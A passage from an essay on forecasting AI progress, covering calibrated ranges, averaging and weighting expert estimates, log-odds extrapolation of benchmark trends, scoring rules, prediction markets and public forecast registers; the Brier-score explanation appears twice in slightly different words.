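In a response to the analysis, Anders Sandberg suggested that pessimists seldom make predictions about a technology, because they think it impossible or irrelevant, or find the date too uncertain. If so, the class of predictions is a poor guide to what biologists in general expected. But this selection may help a planner judging a company's announcement. If the announcement reached the public through the same selection, the class already includes its effect.

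Cultured meat might have been a reasonable reference class for driverless cars in 2015, when companies were promising a product they did not yet know how to make dependable. It would have been a terrible one for AI test scores, which mostly rose faster than forecasters expected, because no calculation can make up for a reference class whose forecast errors run in the opposite direction.

### Ranges from past errors

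Overconfidence needs a different remedy. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Telling people this and urging them to widen their ranges helped little. They still don't know how much wider to go, and the correction is so large that it feels wrong, because they have to accept that something they considered very unlikely is fairly probable.

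Developers can use their past estimation errors to turn a single estimate into a range, as in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method. Suppose a developer sets aside the most extreme misses and finds that the remaining similar projects took between two thirds and two and a half times the estimated time. An estimate of 100 hours then becomes a range of 67 to 250 hours. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because the earlier estimates were too low more often than too high.

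The test with 13 software professionals also shows that feedback alone achieves little. They practised on 11 questions beforehand and learned the actual effort after every task. Before the last three tasks, they had to count how many of their earlier ranges had contained the true value. Even so, on the last five tasks, their 90% ranges contained the actual effort only 68% of the time.

Weather forecasters are an exception. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature almost exactly as often as the forecasters said they would. These forecasters answer the same question every day and find out the next day whether they were right. An engineer who announces one new AI product a year has no comparable chance to learn.

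The professionals' judgement was still useful. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg adjusted the ranges calculated from past errors to contain the true value 68% of the time, as the professionals' ranges did, they were typically 1.7 times as wide as the estimate, compared with 1.3 times for the professionals' ranges. The professionals evidently had some idea which tasks were more uncertain. The most efficient combination used a simple statistical model for the estimate and the model's past errors for the range. Its ranges contained the true value 80% of the time and were typically 1.6 times as wide as the estimate, but this result came from only five tasks.

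### Independent estimates

Averaging several people's estimates reduces scatter. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so averaging four halves it. Averaging also avoids the winner's curse, because an executive who announces the average of five teams' dates is not selecting the earliest and most optimistic one.

Averaging estimates cannot remove an error that everyone shares. In one experiment, 20 professionals estimated a project that had taken 2,400 hours, and their individual estimates averaged about 1,090 hours. Teams reached 1,548 hours after discussion, perhaps because members reminded one another of work they had left out. Jørgensen recommends procedures that combine independent estimates with discussion, such as planning poker. Each developer privately chooses a card with an estimate, and everyone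 shows their cards at once so that nobody's number anchors the others. The group then discusses the differences.

Averaging also worked in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That is a large gain, but averaging could not help much with forecasts of AI test scores, because most participants had made the same mistake. An AI company therefore has reason to ask people with different information, such as a tester, a customer and an engineer from another project, before asking more members of the same team.

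### Weighting experts by their accuracy

A plain average of forecasts gives the worst forecaster as much weight as the best. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before weighting their forecasts. Each expert gives a median and a 90% range for questions from the field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts get a high weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth as often as they should. Those whose ranges miss too often get no weight.

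In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts scored better than plain averages in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. They were somewhat less well calibrated than the averages but much more precise.

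For AI, the test questions could ask about benchmark results due in the next few months, but they would have to resemble the real question closely. Superforecasters had earned their title on other subjects, yet they gave the AI results of the 2022 tournament lower probabilities than the domain experts did. Weighting also cannot correct a bias that all the experts share.

### Extrapolating measured trends

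A forecaster can also ignore developers' opinions and assume that AI will keep improving at the rate it has so far. This removes the developers' plans and motives from the forecast, though these can still affect any scores the developers reported. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend, and even the median forecast did not clearly beat it.

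The forecaster needs a suitable scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores generally follow an S-shaped curve, both over time and as developers use more computing. They rise slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Log-odds turn such a curve into something close to a straight line. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

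Suppose a system answers 2% of questions correctly, and every year its odds of a right answer quadruple, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds. The table compares its scores with a straight line through the first two.

| Year | Score with steady log-odds growth | Straight line from years 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 24.2% |
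| 5 | 95.4% | 29.7% |

The straight line misses nearly all of the progress. A line through years 2 and 3 overshoots instead, predicting an impossible score of 121% for year 5. On the S-shaped curve, the score p rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so the same underlying improvement raises it about five times as fast at 50% as at 95%.

An S-shaped curve can be only slightly more accurate than a straight line when scores are already in the middle of the range. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) used early results in ten categories of task to predict 90 later average scores. The S-shaped curve had a typical error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for the straight line, and was more accurate in eight of the ten categories.

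Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. If 16% of the tasks are impossible to pass, as OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified suggests, the forecaster should replace 1 − p with 0.84 − p. A score of 80% is then close to the maximum, and a slowdown there is weak evidence about progress in general. Even on a sound benchmark, scores above about 90% no longer distinguish between leading models, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), so the forecaster has to move to a harder test.

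Trends also break when their causes change. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes scores as following an S-curve in the logarithm of computing, so each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount to the log-odds. If companies took twice as long to increase their computing tenfold, this part of the improvement would also take twice as long. Sarma and colleagues add that developers may train systems specifically for a popular benchmark, which raises scores faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

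METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete has no ceiling at 100%, but forecasters still have to choose which curve to fit to it. From 2019 to 2025, the length doubled about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the same kind of data and predicted that progress would soon level off unless there was another breakthrough as large as training models to reason before answering. These curves fitted past results better than METR's exponential trend, but they had more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier.

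By November of that year, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as its historical rate. Past data alone could not have shown whether progress would slow down or speed up, so a careful forecaster would have given some probability to both.

### Scoring rules, markets and bets

None of these methods gives a speaker a reason to be honest, but a scoring rule can. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an engineer privately thinks there is a 30% chance of finishing by June. If she says so, her expected score is

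0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

A forecast can be scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, with lower scores being better. An engineer who believes her software has a 30% chance of succeeding has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if she says 30%, and 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 if she says 90%. She therefore does best on average by stating what she believes, as long as she cares more about the score than about what she could gain by saying 90%. A founder seeking investment probably doesn't. A scoring rule also can't correct sincere overconfidence. Participants in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments still overrated themselves, even though they earned the most by answering honestly.

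A prediction market pays people for correcting one another's forecasts. Traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a product is ready by June. A price of 40 cents would suggest a probability of about 40%. An employee who knows the product will be late can profit by selling the contract, without contradicting a manager in a meeting.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' experts. Google's markets were still too optimistic, but such errors generally shrank over time, and traders with more experience or better past results tended to bet against these errors. The study is unusually relevant to AI engineers because the traders were employees betting on their own company's prospects. However, a market needs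 a claim that someone can score, which excludes predictions such as AI will "approach human reasoning".

A bet gives two people the same incentive as a market, but it is less informative about their beliefs than a market price, because someone offered good odds may bet on an event they think is unlikely. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, but one would need to know the probability Yudkowsky gave the event to judge his calibration.

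### Public registers and self-grading

That medal is the only success so far in AI Forecast Ledger's public register, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By 4 September 2026, five of its 11 forecasts had been settled, four of them as misses. The register is meant to collect the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is not an estimate for developers in general. A fairer register would select forecasts by a fixed rule, such as including every dated claim in a company's official announcements.

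The ledger publishes its evidence and the rule used for each verdict, so readers can disagree, and they have some reason to. It scores Hinton's forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists, although he had predicted that software would be better at reading images. It also counts Altman's statement about agents joining the workforce as a miss, although he wrote only that they might. Registers could make speakers more careful because bad forecasts would count against them, but this works less well if speakers can blame the scoring. Agreeing on the rule with the speaker in advance would remove that excuse.

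Forecasters can also grade their own predictions. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it published both of the averages it calculated, so readers could see how much the result depended on the method of averaging. Amodei's spoken assessment of his prediction about code was much less informative, because he qualified it only when his interviewer asked.

The AI Futures Project's repeated changes to its forecast dates show that it responds to evidence, but they do not yet show that the new dates are more accurate.

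Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence reduces the motive to exaggerate, but it can leave forecasters without the inside knowledge that developers have. Most of the independent panels that forecast AI test scores from 2021 onwards predicted scores that were too low, so an independent forecaster's record needs checking for bias as much as a developer's does.
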